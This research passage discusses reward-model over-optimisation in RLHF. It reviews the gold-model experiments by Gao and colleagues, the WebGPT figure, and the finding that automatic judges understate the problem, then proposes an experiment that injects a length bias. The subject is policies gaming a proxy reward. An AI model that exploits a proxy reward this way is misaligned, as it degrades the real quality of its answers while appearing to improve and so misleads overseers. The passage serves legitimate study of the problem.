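Shared rater bias cannot explain all over-optimisation. The gold model supplied every label in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the proxy had no rater bias to learn, yet the gold reward still fell. But those experiments cannot show how much worse the decline would be with human labels.

The observational studies do not measure this either. The 2% figure for WebGPT is a share of the rise in the proxy reward and does not measure how much the answers lost in quality. Calling a preference for length or agreement an error also requires a standard other than the labels, and people often disagree about which standard is right. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the effect of each.

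Automatic judges can understate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. They found more over-optimisation when they evaluated the same policies with a separate language model that had not seen those data.

A controlled experiment could measure the effect of a chosen bias. Researchers could add a fixed bonus for length to a gold model's scores before labelling the pairs, then train one set of proxies on these labels and another on unbiased ones. They would optimise policies against each set and judge the policies by the original gold scores. Repeating this with more labels would show how much of the decline in gold score remains as sampling error shrinks. To apply the result to human preferences, they would also need to estimate the raters' actual bias, for example by having experts compare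 answers of different lengths after checking their content.
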